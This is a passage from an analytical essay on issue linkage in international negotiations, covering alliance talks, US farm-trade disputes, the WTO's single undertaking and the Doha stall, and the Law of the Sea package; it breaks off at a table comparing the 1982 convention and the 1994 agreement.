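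The bias can also run the other way. Some sceptics think that governments add issues only once agreement on the main one is already likely. Linked talks would then succeed more often even if linkage had no effect. The political scientist James Morrow raised a different doubt, that the other side may read an offer to link as a sign of weakness and hold out for more.

### Trade offers in alliance talks

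Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, addressed the lack of data on failed negotiations. He took successful negotiations from a database of alliance treaties and searched published diplomatic histories for talks that had collapsed. These histories drew on the archives of many countries, whereas one foreign ministry's papers would have revealed only that country's failures. His full dataset covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European state. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

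He treated each negotiation as one case, however many states took part. Researchers often split negotiations among several states into pairs of countries, which can be misleading. Belgium and Turkey, for example, are allies through NATO mainly because both wanted an alliance with the United States, so looking at those two countries alone would not explain their alliance.

Poast looked for offers of trade cooperation because governments usually negotiate trade and alliances separately, so combining them was probably a deliberate tactic. For successful talks, he checked whether the treaty contained a trade clause. For failed talks, he counted any trade offer that the histories mentioned. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain demanded that Spain open those colonies to trade, and Spain refused. This counts as a trade offer, even though Britain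 was asking Spain for a trade concession instead of offering it one.

Poast dealt with selection by matching each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not. The difference in success rates between the two groups is the estimated effect of the offer. When he later applied the method to the years before 1860, the characteristics he matched on included the size of the smallest participant's army, the number of states, whether they all shared borders and whether a major crisis was near.

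According to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, linkage raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. But historians may have been less likely to record trade offers that failed. If they recorded ten offers, eight of which led to an alliance, but omitted four from talks that failed, the true success rate would be 57 percent instead of 80. After allowing for such omissions, Poast calculated that the effect could be at most 23 points.

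There are also very few linked cases. The dataset contains only 12 trade offers and 8 offers of aid from 1815 to 1945. At least one of the trade offers came before 1860, so the main result is based on at most 11. Among 11 negotiations, an effect of 36 percentage points means that about four succeeded that would otherwise have failed.

Matching also removes only the differences that a researcher measures. Poast's later book, *Arguing About Alliances*, points to two differences that may matter a great deal. According to a roundtable at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the book argues that alliance talks tend to succeed when the states have compatible war plans. When the plans conflict, talks are likely to fail, especially if the states have attractive alternatives, which raise their no-deal values. Poast's list of matching variables for the years before 1860 includes neither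 the compatibility of war plans nor the states' alternatives. If governments with compatible plans were also more willing to offer trade, the estimated effect of the trade offer would include some of the effect of the plans, even after matching on that list.

For 1815 to 1859, Poast found that a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. He had expected no benefit in those years, because free-trade agreements became an accepted tool of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. Before then, many foreigners suspected that Britain promoted free trade for its own advantage, so a trade offer was probably worth less to them. Some of the early offers may also have been demands like the one Britain made of Spain. Poast warns that the sample is too small for much confidence, and the same caution should apply to the positive result after 1860.

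### Trade clauses and vulnerable allies

Poast also tested whether linkage makes states keep their alliances. He studied buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals, as Poland did between the world wars. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, so buffer states face a high risk of invasion, and their allies have strong reasons to abandon them.

*Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* compares buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions with buffer states in other alliance arrangements. The states with trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations, fewer attacks by third parties and fewer opportunistic violations by their own allies. Poast reasons that if linkage helps in such a hard case, it should help in nearly any context.

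That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A government may be more willing to sign a trade clause with a buffer state that it already intends to defend, in which case the clause would reflect the commitment rather than cause it. If the ally also traded heavily with the buffer state, it would have had a reason to protect that trade even without a clause.

Selection affects studies of compliance more generally. Earlier research found that allies broke their obligations only about a quarter of the time, but 41 percent of the alliance negotiations in Poast's dataset failed. He suggests that governments may keep most of their alliances partly because they avoid signing those that they or their partners would be likely to break.

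### Bringing exporters into a farm dispute

Poast's test treats each state as a single decision-maker, whereas Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examines how linkage changes politics within a country. She studied US negotiations over farm trade with Japan and with the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Agriculture is a demanding test because farmers are well organised, rural districts often have more seats than their populations warrant, and consumers seldom campaign for cheaper imported food.

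Suppose the United States asks Japan to import rice. If the talks cover only rice, Japanese farmers lobby against the deal and Japanese carmakers stay out of it. But if the agreement would also cut foreign tariffs on cars, protecting rice would mean fewer sales abroad for the carmakers. They then have a reason to lobby for the farm concession, and politicians who accept it can count on their support.

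The carmakers will make this effort only if they believe that the car tariffs depend on rice. Otherwise they can wait for the government to settle cars separately. Davis argues that an institution makes the link credible when its members commit at the outset to an all-or-nothing agenda. Governments can reinforce the link by holding up talks on other subjects when the farm talks stall.

*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), an earlier version of the study, scored the strength of each link from 0 to 3. Talks on farm goods alone scored 0. Loosely connected talks, such as those of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), scored 1. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s, in which governments could choose which of the final agreements to sign, scored 2. The Uruguay Round scored 3, as did legal complaints that covered both farm and industrial goods.

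She then estimated how each factor, including American threats, economic growth and the government's budget, changed the chance of no, minor or major liberalisation, while holding the others at their averages. For Japan, moving from no link to the strongest link raised the chance of major liberalisation by about 70 percentage points, plus or minus 11. The strongest American threat raised it by 38 points. Strong links also made liberalisation more likely in the European Union.

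A ruling against Japan in a single-issue legal case under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, had an effect of 66 points, almost as large as that of the strongest link. Such rulings had no significant effect on the European Union, so linkage was the more dependable method.

Domestic politics also helps explain why a package may succeed where a threat fails. When the United States made a specific threat, the estimated chance of major liberalisation was 15 percent if Japan's ruling party held 40 percent of the seats in the lower house, and 74 percent if it held 60 percent. A weak government could not risk angering farmers by giving in to foreign pressure. Davis did not find that the effect of linkage depended on the party's seat share, probably because a package also gave the government something to offer other voters.

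Japan's decisions on rice and fish illustrate the mechanism. In December 1991 the head of GATT proposed a single text covering every subject in the Uruguay Round. Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. In 1993 Japan agreed to end its ban on rice imports. At an APEC meeting in 1998, where members could accept or refuse each part of the agenda, Japanese business said little about fish and the government refused to make even a small concession. Linkage may not fully explain the rice decision, since the government also passed a spending package for rural areas when it ratified the Uruguay Round.

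The evidence from beef is more mixed. Japan enlarged its import quota after bilateral talks in 1971 and 1984, and also in the Tokyo Round. In 1988, after the United States had brought a GATT complaint, Japan agreed to abolish the quota. It only lowered its tariff in the Uruguay Round, but linkage had less left to achieve by then because the quota, the largest barrier, was already gone. The European Union, by contrast, kept its ban on hormone-treated beef through three disputes with the United States but cut its beef export subsidies by 38 percent in the Uruguay Round.

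The main weakness of the statistical result is that Davis counted each product as a separate case. The Uruguay Round supplies about 21 of her 156 Japanese cases and 26 of her 114 European ones. These cases shared the same deadline and economic conditions, so they are closer to one test of strong linkage than to 47, and the margin of 11 points is probably too narrow. If the round had collapsed, nearly all the strongly linked cases would have counted as failures.

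Other differences between the rounds could also explain part of the effect. The United States offered to reform its own farm programmes in the Uruguay Round but not in the Tokyo Round. According to *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa's review of Davis's book, governments treated agriculture as a side issue in the Tokyo Round. A government that wants farm reform enough to make its own concessions will probably also insist more firmly on the link, so it is hard to tell how much of the Uruguay Round's success came from the link and how much from that determination.

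Governments can also choose where to negotiate. Foulon (2022), in *Path dependency in issue linkages and institutional choices*, studied South Korea to explain why some countries refused further farm liberalisation in the next world trade round but accepted it in bilateral agreements that let them exclude sensitive sectors. He argues that governments pick the institution whose links let them open farm trade with limited political damage. If so, comparing institutions partly measures which concessions governments were already prepared to make.

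More recent work by the political scientist Boram Lee suggests that linkage can divide domestic groups as well as unite them. In her case studies on trade and the environment, groups with ties abroad that help them press for enforcement tend to support linkage, while groups without such ties tend to oppose it. A government therefore cannot assume that everyone who cares about the second issue will support the package.

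### The links Nixon refused

Exporters helped open Japan's rice market, but the link between Okinawa and textiles served an American industry that wanted protection. Musgrave attributes Nixon's choices to the president's control of the agenda. In his model, Congress and the foreign government can each veto a deal, but only the president can propose one. A president can therefore combine issues to get a result he wants and exclude links that others want.

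Nixon used the second power in the case of Taiwan. In April 1971 his Treasury secretary, John Connally, suggested threatening to withdraw American forces from Taiwan and other Asian textile exporters if they refused to limit their sales. Nixon and Kissinger rejected the idea. Without Connally's knowledge, they were preparing a secret opening to Communist China, and bargaining over Taiwan's security could have upset it. Nixon said the link would interfere with a "much bigger game". He also turned down an adviser's suggestion to offer Taiwan submarines as an inducement. Musgrave's explanation is convincing for Taiwan, but the opening to China does less to explain why Nixon would not put similar pressure on South Korea.

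Canada's car exports to the United States were soaring, and American officials wanted to revise the agreement that had removed most tariffs on them. But the United States lacked leverage. It had nothing comparable to Okinawa to withhold, and it could not credibly threaten to stop defending a neighbour whose security was so closely tied to its own. By 1972 the administration had largely given up.

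A dataset of link offers would include Okinawa but not Taiwan or Canada, where the president either rejected a link or had none to make. The links researchers can observe are therefore likely to be those that leaders thought would work without unacceptable drawbacks. Even a perfect estimate of their success rate would be too optimistic for a government that added issues less carefully.

The Okinawa case also shows that a link can win a promise long before the promise is kept. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, promised to limit textile exports when he met Nixon in November 1969, but the textile makers were an important part of his political coalition and he could not get the limits adopted. In the summer of 1971 Nixon imposed a surtax on imports, and he later gave Japan until 15 October to settle the dispute, refusing to say what would happen afterwards. Japan signed on that day, and the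 US Senate approved the return of Okinawa in November. Because Nixon made these additional threats, the result cannot be credited to the Okinawa link alone.

Secrecy may have contributed to the delay. Sato had insisted on hiding the textile promise, so Japanese voters who wanted Okinawa back had no clear reason to press the textile makers to give way. The exporters Davis studied could campaign for farm reform because the link to their own gains was public. A secret link can persuade a leader, but it is unlikely to create the domestic coalition needed to carry out the deal.

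### Larger groups and rivals

None of these studies tests whether linkage helps a large group of states agree. In Poast's data for 1815 to 1859, no negotiation had more than five participants. More than a hundred countries took part in the Uruguay Round, but Davis measured only what Japan and the European Union conceded to the United States. Her results do not show whether the round as a whole was more likely to succeed because it covered so many subjects.

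A dataset of failed trade talks may eventually help show whether linkage makes agreement more likely. In *What Can We Learn from Failed Negotiations?*, Konken and Lee report that governments often fail to conclude investment treaties and trade agreements. They expect trade agreements to fail more often, because these cover more issues and may include several countries, while investment treaties follow rigid templates. Even if they are right, it will be hard to separate the effect of extra issues from that of extra countries.

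There is also little evidence on linkage between rivals. States negotiating an alliance usually have an enemy in common, and Japan and most members of the European Union were American allies. Poast argues that if linkage works when a state's survival is at stake, it should work in easier settings. But high stakes are only one source of difficulty. Trade with a rival may help pay for its army rather than strengthen a partner, so a trade offer can be riskier to make and harder to believe than the same offer to an ally.

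## What did the WTO's single undertaking achieve, and why did it stall?

The Uruguay Round produced the largest package deal in trade history. Governments negotiated it under the single undertaking, the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed and that every member accepts all the results. The next round, launched in Doha in 2001, used the same rule and failed. Comparing the two rounds helps separate the effects of the rule from the effects of the conditions in which governments used it.

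### From a timetable to a treaty

GATT, the WTO's predecessor, began in 1948 with 23 signatories and had 128 by the time the WTO absorbed it, according to the United Nations. Its most-favoured-nation rule required each member to give every other member the lowest tariff it gave anyone. If the United States and the European Community cut their tariffs on machinery for each other, Brazilian exporters paid the lower tariffs too, even if Brazil had offered nothing in return. Steinberg explains in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009) that large countries tolerated this for most of GATT's first 35 years because they had little interest in selling to small markets.

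The declaration that launched the Tokyo Round in the 1970s called the talks "one undertaking", whose elements would "move forward together". That wording governed only the pace of the talks and, as Wolfe (2008) recounts in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, had no bearing on the outcome. Most developing countries stayed out of several of the round's optional codes on subsidies and other trade barriers.

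Disagreement over the agenda nearly stalled the next round. In June 1986, the trade news bulletin SUNS (1986) described two rival drafts. One ruled out any decision on services, investment and intellectual property, while the other, from nine industrialised states, put all three on the agenda. GATT's *Punta del Este Declaration* (1986) covered all three subjects but launched the services talks in a separate part of the text. It also promised negotiations on agriculture, textiles and tropical products, which many developing countries wanted.

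The declaration treated "the launching, the conduct and the implementation of the outcome" as parts of a single undertaking. This went further than the Tokyo wording but did not clearly oblige every government to accept every agreement. The declaration left ministers to decide, once they had all the results, how to put them into effect.

Wolfe reports three accounts of how the phrase "single undertaking" acquired its later legal meaning. Some participants say its drafters wanted to tie services to the rest of the round, against the wishes of Brazil and India. Others credit American negotiators in 1990, who feared a repeat of the Tokyo Round's fragmented codes and had to submit their results to Congress as one package. A third account dates the change to 1991, when plans for a common dispute settlement system led negotiators to consider a common organisation. All three may be partly right,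 since the phrase could have begun as a procedural term and gained its legal meaning later.

### What governments exchanged

The four subjects in the table carried much of the bargain. Each member gained on some and conceded on others, so the summary simplifies.

| Subject | What members accepted | Who mainly gained | Who mainly conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Limits on farm subsidies and import barriers | Farm exporters, such as Argentina and the United States | The European Community and Japan |
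| Textiles and clothing | An end to import quotas over ten years | Clothing exporters in developing countries | The United States and the European Community |
| Services | Common rules, with each member choosing which markets to open | Banks, telephone companies and other firms, mostly in rich countries | Members that opened their markets |
| Intellectual property | Minimum standards, including at least 20 years of patent protection | Owners of patents and copyrights, mostly in rich countries | Developing countries |

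Wolfe and Ungphakorn, a former WTO secretariat member, describe two of the main bargains (*Trade, Law and Development*, 2025). Members accepted the new intellectual property rules in return for lower barriers to textiles, and agreed to protect place names for food and drink, such as feta, in return for farm reform.

None of these trades would have been easy within a single subject. A country that exported clothing and held few patents had little to gain from an agreement on patents alone, just as the United States had little to gain from one on clothing. The package also won domestic support, including from Japanese exporters who pressed their government to make concessions on rice.

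Most governments got less than they had sought. The United States initially demanded the abolition of farm subsidies, but the final agreement fell far short of that. Wolfe argues that the single undertaking made it harder for a government to judge the whole agreement by one disappointment.

### How the package bound everyone

Governments concluded the Uruguay Round in 1994 with a Final Act that opened the WTO Agreement for acceptance "as a whole". Under Article XIV, a government that ratified the agreement also accepted the 17 trade agreements in its annexes. Later applicants must also accept them all. A few plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that choose to accept them, are in a separate annex.

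A developing country might still have preferred to stay in the old GATT, where it enjoyed low tariffs without the new obligations. The United States and the European Community removed that option. Steinberg describes a plan, which their negotiators called "the power play", with three steps:

1. The two would withdraw from the original GATT of 1947, which would end their most-favoured-nation obligations to its members.
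2. They would join a new treaty, GATT 1994, with substantively identical text but a separate legal existence.
3. They would owe the new treaty's tariff guarantees only to countries that accepted all the WTO's multilateral agreements.

The plan made refusing the deal worse for a reluctant country, as a threat to cut off aid would. A country that preferred its old GATT rights to the package now had to sign or lose guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Countries that preferred the package also signed, so the list of members doesn't show which of them gained.

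### Exchange or coercion?

Steinberg interprets the episode as an exercise of power through consensus. Every government kept a formal veto, but the two members with the largest markets had changed the consequences of using it. In his earlier article, he calls consensus in world trade talks "organized hypocrisy", because it lets members honour the equality of states while unequal power decides the results.

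Other evidence suggests that developing countries made a worthwhile exchange. They gained new limits on rich countries' barriers to textiles and tropical products, and a stronger system for settling disputes. Under the old GATT, a government accused of breaking the rules could block a ruling against itself. The WTO adopted rulings automatically unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. This had some value for small exporters facing American pressure, because American law allowed the president to retaliate against practices that the United States alone had judged unfair.

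The two views use different baselines. Compared with the GATT as it had worked for decades, the package required developing countries to make concessions in return for market access they already had. But by the 1980s American industries were demanding reciprocity from every trading partner, so developing countries might have lost that access anyway. If it was already eroding, the package hurt them less than Steinberg's account suggests.

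On balance, the exit from GATT looks like coercion, though the package behind it contained real gains for some of the coerced countries. Large clothing and farm exporters probably did well. A poor country with few exports in either sector gained much less in return for writing and enforcing a patent law. The timing was also uneven, since importers could keep quotas on about half of their textile trade until the last day of the ten-year transition. Wolfe notes that many observers came to see the bargain as lopsided. Developing countries entered the next round determined not to accept more rules that they barely understood and could not afford to carry out.

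The package achieved wide membership. By August 2024 the WTO had 166 members, and none had ever left. This is good evidence that governments prefer membership to exclusion, but not that they would have preferred the package to the old GATT.

Members' obligations are less uniform than the single undertaking implies. When a country cannot refuse an agreement, it has more reason to demand exemptions within it. Under the Doha texts of early 2008, the poorest members would not have had to cut any industrial tariffs, and some other developing countries would have done little more than lower their legal ceilings towards the tariffs they already charged.

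### What the Doha Declaration required

Paragraph 47 of the Doha Declaration applies the single undertaking to "the conduct, conclusion and entry into force of the outcome of the negotiations". Negotiators chose each term carefully, and Wolfe explains what each one means:

- "Conduct" means that talks on all the subjects proceed at the same time, so no member has to settle its most painful subject first.
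- "Conclusion" means that nothing is agreed until everything and everybody is agreed.
- "Entry into force" implies that the new rules bind no member until they bind all of them.

The last term protects a government from giving something up for a concession it never receives. If India cut its industrial tariffs and the US Congress then rejected the treaty, India would have opened its market for nothing. But taken literally, the term would let one slow parliament delay the entire package, and members never settled how a simultaneous start would work.

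Paragraph 47 also contains two exceptions. It leaves reform of the dispute system outside the single undertaking, and it lets members put early agreements into effect, provisionally or definitively, and count them when assessing the overall balance. The second exception was hard to use while members still hoped for a full package. A government that allowed an early agreement on customs procedures, for example, would have given up something it could trade for farm reform. Members turned to this exception only after the round had stalled, and the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013 followed.

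### The road to July 2008

Ministers failed to launch a round in Seattle in 1999 but succeeded in Doha two years later, after dropping labour rights from the agenda and promising talks on development. The agenda still included four subjects that many developing countries resisted: investment, competition policy, government procurement and customs procedures. At Cancún in 2003, a coalition of developing countries opposed these subjects and called for an end to American and European farm subsidies. The meeting collapsed, and in July 2004 members revived the round by dropping all four subjects except customs procedures.

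The remaining bargain centred on agriculture and industrial goods. In 2005 ministers agreed in Hong Kong that the two should show a "comparably high level of ambition", but not on how to measure it. The chair of the industrial talks reported that members insisted on judging the balance for themselves. In June 2007 Brazil's foreign minister said another meeting had failed because the "exchange rate" between farm offers and industrial demands was too high. Services had a similar problem, because one side thought progress there depended on agriculture and the other thought the reverse.

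Ministers from a smaller group of members met in Geneva in July 2008 to settle the formulas for cutting tariffs and subsidies, known as modalities. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, later reported that positions had converged on 18 of the 20 topics on his list. The talks broke down on the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs temporarily when imports surged. The United States would accept tariffs above the existing ceilings only if imports had risen by 40 percent, while India, with support from China, wanted a much lower threshold. Ministers never reached cotton, a sensitive subject for the United States.

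A ministerial conference in 2009 hardly discussed the Doha Round, and a stocktaking in 2010 was inconclusive (Wolfe 2010, *Endogenous Learning and Consensual Understanding in Multilateral Negotiations*). In 2015 ministers recorded that they no longer agreed on whether to reaffirm the Doha mandate.

### Was the rule to blame?

The July meeting seems to show the harm the rule can do, since disagreement on one topic kept 18 others from taking effect. Wolfe and Ungphakorn call the package a "straitjacket" and count it among the reasons the round failed. Pauwelyn (2026) uses the same word for the WTO's single package in *A framework for WTO reform*.

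But members could not simply have adopted the 18 topics, because many of the positions that had converged were conditional offers. The United States, for example, would lower the ceiling on its farm subsidies only in return for better access to foreign markets. Without that link, it would probably have withdrawn the offer.

In a 2008 paper written shortly before the breakdown, Wolfe asked ten questions about how the WTO would work without the single undertaking, including whether members needed rounds at all. Talks on agriculture and services had started separately in 2000, as the Uruguay Round agreements required, and made no progress. This is useful evidence that members do need rounds, but it is not decisive, because governments already expected a new round and had reason to save their concessions for it.

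Three rounds are too few to show whether the single undertaking makes negotiations longer, because membership and the number of subjects grew along with the use of the rule. The Tokyo Round, where the rule did not affect the outcome, lasted six years with about 100 participants. The Uruguay Round took more than seven years with 123, although ministers had planned to finish in four. By July 2008, the Doha Round had lasted nearly seven years with about 150.

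Keeping the package but voting on it would probably not have worked. The WTO's treaty allows voting in most cases, but members have voted only once, to admit Ecuador in 1995, and soon decided it was a mistake. Wolfe and Ungphakorn think that regular voting would destroy the organisation. If a majority ordered the United States to rewrite its farm law and Congress refused, the United States would not comply, and a package that large members ignored would be worth little to the rest.

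Wolfe concluded in 2008 that the WTO could not succeed without the single undertaking. In a later article with Ungphakorn, he gave more weight to its drawbacks but still held that bundling issues can help members reach consensus. This shift seems justified, because the rule gave members a reason to make concessions but couldn't create a package that all of them wanted.

### What had changed since the Uruguay Round

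Between the Uruguay and Doha rounds, the consequences of using a veto changed more than the number of formal vetoes. The number is a weak explanation for the stall by itself, since the Uruguay Round had 123 participants and finished. A country that rejected the Uruguay package stood to lose its old rights in the largest markets, whereas one that blocked the Doha package kept all its existing WTO rights and so had much less to lose if there was no deal. The single undertaking had forced reluctant countries to accept the whole Uruguay package, but in the Doha Round it let them block the whole package with little loss to themselves.

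Steinberg gives a legal reason why the United States and the European Union could not repeat their exit. By 2009 the United States had preferential trade agreements with 15 countries, and the EU with about 40. These agreements contained their own most-favoured-nation guarantees, so the partners would have kept their market access even if the WTO had collapsed. This explains only part of the change, because Brazil, China and India had no such agreement with either power in 2008. The obstacle to excluding those three was more likely the cost of closing markets to such large economies.

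Developing countries had also become harder to divide. If several countries oppose a text on a single issue, a large state can break the coalition by offering one of them a better deal. Steinberg argues that developing countries protected themselves against this in the Doha Round by bundling issues. Suppose one country wants a farm safeguard, a second wants cotton reform and a third wants lenient industrial tariffs. If each promises to support all three demands, any country that accepts a private offer loses its partners' support on its own priority. The United States and Europe had used linkage to close the Uruguay Round on their terms, and developing countries were now using it to resist those terms.

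Economic power had shifted as well. In GATT's early years, the United States produced about 65 percent of the members' combined output. By 1973 its share had fallen below 40 percent, and the European Community's had passed 20 percent. For decades the two could settle a position with Canada and Japan and present it to everyone else. By the Doha Round, the central group consisted of the United States, the EU, Brazil and India, whose views on liberalisation were much further apart. Market size explains why Brazil and India had to be included in the negotiations, but not why no deal suited all four.

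The Doha Round may have stalled partly because there was too little left to trade. In the 1990s members had concluded separate agreements on information technology, telecommunications and financial services. Wolfe suggests that the round lost some of its strongest supporters as a result, since those industries already had what they wanted. Dropping investment, competition and procurement from the agenda removed more potential gains for Europe and Japan. Some of the remaining offers would have changed little in practice. The American subsidy ceiling under discussion in July 2008 was roughly twice what the United States was then spending, and many developing countries offered to cut legal maximum tariffs that were far above the ones they charged.

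Economists disagreed about whether the round was worth much, and the negotiators were unsure too. Even the largest developing-country delegations admitted that they did not really know how well off they would be without a deal. Wolfe therefore treats some of the delay as time spent learning, which a complex negotiation needs. That view was reasonable in 2008, but negotiators did not agree on a full package in the years that followed.

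The most convincing explanation for the stall is that countries were comfortable without a deal and stood to gain little from the one on offer. A richer package might have won them over anyway, and a credible threat might have persuaded them to accept a modest one. The single undertaking made agreement harder by requiring it on every subject, but dropping that requirement would not have increased the gains on offer.

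### The critical-mass alternative

In a critical-mass agreement, members that account for most of the trade in a sector accept new commitments and extend the benefits to everyone. The others can free ride, but they trade too little for the participants to mind. Suppose ending all tariffs on computers would be worth 10 to a country's exporters, and opening its own market would do its government political harm equal to 6. If members with 70 percent of the trade take part, the exporters gain about 7, which outweighs the harm, so the country joins. If those members have only 50 percent, the exporters gain about 5 and the country stays out.

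Governments used this method in the Uruguay Round, when members with more than 70 percent of the trade in certain sectors agreed to end their tariffs. The separate agreements of the 1990s followed it too, but Wolfe considers them a misleading precedent because they completed unfinished business from the Uruguay Round and did not disturb its overall balance. He observes that most WTO talks already work this way in their early stages, with the most interested members drafting a text that later goes into the package.

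Adeyemi (2021), in *A 'Critical Mass' Approach to Negotiations in the WTO*, examines whether this approach could replace the usual methods and concludes that it would not suit every negotiation. Whether it suits a negotiation depends partly on whether the participants can tolerate free riders. This is difficult in fisheries, because fleets outside the agreement can catch the fish that members leave in the sea.

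A critical-mass deal on computers works when the participants both export and import them, because each then gains and loses in the same sector. But a government that cuts farm subsidies often wants concessions in other sectors, such as lower industrial tariffs or a more open banking market. Once negotiators add those subjects, they are negotiating a package again.

When a group of members does agree on new rules, it still needs a legal way to bring them into the WTO. From 2021, about 70 members adopted new rules on the regulation of services by writing them into their own lists of commitments, which did not require everyone's consent. An agreement that fits neither goods nor services has to enter the treaty's annex of plurilateral agreements. That requires consensus, so any member can still veto it even though the single undertaking has been abandoned. The NUS Centre for International Law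 reports that 123 members agreed on a text to make investment easier in February 2024, but India opposed adding it to the annex. Members also blocked an agreement on electronic commerce in February 2025.

India, South Africa and Namibia have argued that such agreements divert attention from subjects that matter more to developing countries. Wolfe and Ungphakorn doubt this, since many developing countries support the investment text. Still, the separate agreements of the 1990s support the objection to some extent. A rich country that gets what it wants most through small agreements has less reason to make concessions on agriculture, where many poorer members most want them.

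## Why did the Law of the Sea package win most states but not the United States?

Between 1973 and 1982, governments at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea negotiated one treaty on nearly every use of the ocean. In *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, Koh, a diplomat from Singapore who presided over the end of the conference, counts 25 agenda items and 164 participating states. Most states have since joined the resulting convention, but the United States has not.

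Governments wanted a single treaty because separate ones had disappointed them. A conference in 1958 had produced four conventions on the sea, and states could join whichever they liked. According to the United Nations' *185th Plenary meeting* (1982), Jamaica's prime minister, Edward Seaga, thought this choice meant the conventions could not claim to be universal. Neither that conference nor another in 1960 settled how far from shore a state's territorial sea should extend.

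### What states traded

The traditional limit was three nautical miles, but by the 1970s some states claimed 200. In *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, Koh (1983) explains that a few rich countries had built factory ships that were emptying some fishing grounds. Coastal states argued that 99 percent of the world's catch came from within 200 miles of land, and that they would look after the fish better if they controlled those waters. They also wanted the oil and gas under the seabed.

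Countries with large navies and merchant fleets feared that wider territorial sea claims would close their routes. In a strait 20 miles wide, a three-mile limit leaves a 14-mile corridor of high seas down the middle. A 12-mile limit removes that corridor, so every ship has to cross some state's territorial sea.

The convention gave each side what it cared about most. Coastal states got a 12-mile territorial sea and a 200-mile exclusive economic zone, where they control the fish and minerals but other states' ships may still sail. Maritime powers got a right of passage for ships and aircraft through international straits.

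The third part of the trade covered minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's zone. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, had asked the UN General Assembly to consider using them in the interests of mankind. Developing countries, many of which had been colonies in 1958, wanted a share of this wealth before a few industrial states took it.

The United States had a long coastline and a large navy, so it gained from both the economic zones and the navigation rights. Its main concession was on the seabed, where its companies were among the few that might be able to mine.

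### How the conference held the package together

The conference adopted a "gentleman's agreement" to seek consensus and to vote on matters of substance only after exhausting every effort to reach it. Two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the states at that session, first had to agree that these efforts had been exhausted (United Nations, 2014). Unlike in the WTO's consensus system, no state had a permanent veto, but a majority could not quickly outvote a minority.

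Delegates began with many competing proposals and no draft treaty. In 1975 they asked the chairmen of the three main committees to write a single negotiating text. The chairmen had no instructions on substance, and delegations found the chairmen's drafts hard to change. After 1977, the conference's leaders would revise the combined text only if a change had widespread and substantial support. A state that disliked a clause therefore had to win allies to remove it, instead of just objecting.

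Negotiators divided the 25 subjects among many smaller groups, some of them private, because 160 delegations could not bargain in one room. The conference's president told delegations they could reserve their position on any provision until they were satisfied on other issues vital to them. A naval power could help draft the fishing rules but wait to see the rules on straits before committing itself.

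The treaty also bans reservations except where an article expressly permits them. A reservation is a statement that lets a state join a treaty but opt out of particular provisions. Without this ban, the United States could have accepted everything except the seabed rules, and a country beside a strait could have accepted everything except the right of passage.

In April 1982 the United States, which had long insisted on consensus, called for a vote. The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

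### The seabed bargain

Part XI of the convention declares the deep seabed and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind". No state may claim sovereignty over them. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the treaty's members, manages them and must share the financial benefits equitably. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) shows how the drafters planned to combine private and international mining:

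1. A company with a member state's sponsorship applies for an area large enough for two mines. It divides the area into halves of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data on both.
2. The Authority reserves one half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.
3. The applicant may mine the other half under a contract, and pays the Authority.

The applicant has reason to divide the area fairly because it does not know which half it will keep. But a reserved site is of little use to a country without mining ships or engineers, so the 1982 text also required members to fund one mine for the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment and know-how on the open market, contractors had to supply theirs on fair commercial terms. A contractor could use another firm's technology only if that firm promised to make it available to the Enterprise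 too. These duties would have lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

The treaty also limited how much miners could produce, which protected developing countries that dug up the same metals on land.

Besides receiving a share of the income, developing countries would therefore own part of the industry, learn how to run it and have a say in how fast it grew. Seaga described the design as a compromise between the developing countries' voting majority and the industrial countries' money and technology.

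### Why Reagan refused

President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign. His statement, which the Reagan Library (1982) reproduces, praised the navigation rules and most of the other provisions. All five of the problems he listed concerned the seabed:

- The rules would deter mining.
- The United States would have too little say in decisions.
- Amendments could bind it without its approval.
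- Companies would have to transfer private technology, and national liberation movements might share in the benefits.
- Future miners had no assured access.

Koh thought the treaty had already met the industry's practical needs. Under an attached resolution, consortia that had already invested in exploration got the exclusive right to explore their sites, and later an automatic right to a mining contract. A multinational consortium could qualify even if only one of its partners' countries signed, so some American firms might have benefited without the United States signing. Koh also argued that the production limits would have "no bite", since they left room for every mine that anyone was likely to open in the next 20 years.

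Koh had helped make the treaty he was defending, and his argument about access covered existing investors, while Reagan's complaint was about future ones. But Reagan conceded that demand did not yet justify commercial mining, so the United States had little to lose immediately. His administration was probably more concerned about the precedent of compulsory technology transfer and an international body it could not control.

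Better seabed rules might not have changed Reagan's mind. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* quotes his diary for 29 June 1982, where he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The foundation opposes the treaty, but the entry is strong evidence that Reagan's objections went beyond those in his public statement. If so, no concession on mining would have created a zone of agreement while he was president.

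Other governments worried about going ahead without Washington. In the UK Parliament's *Law of the Sea Convention*, the minister Douglas Hurd warned before the vote that a treaty without the United States would be "seriously defective". Reagan noted that the states that voted no or abstained produced more than 60 percent of the world's output. Without them, the Enterprise would have had few members able to pay for its mine.

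### How the 1994 agreement changed the price

In 1990 the UN secretary-general began informal talks on revising Part XI. The talks led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which, despite its title, replaced much of Part XI. Governments adopted it a few months before the convention took effect.

| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
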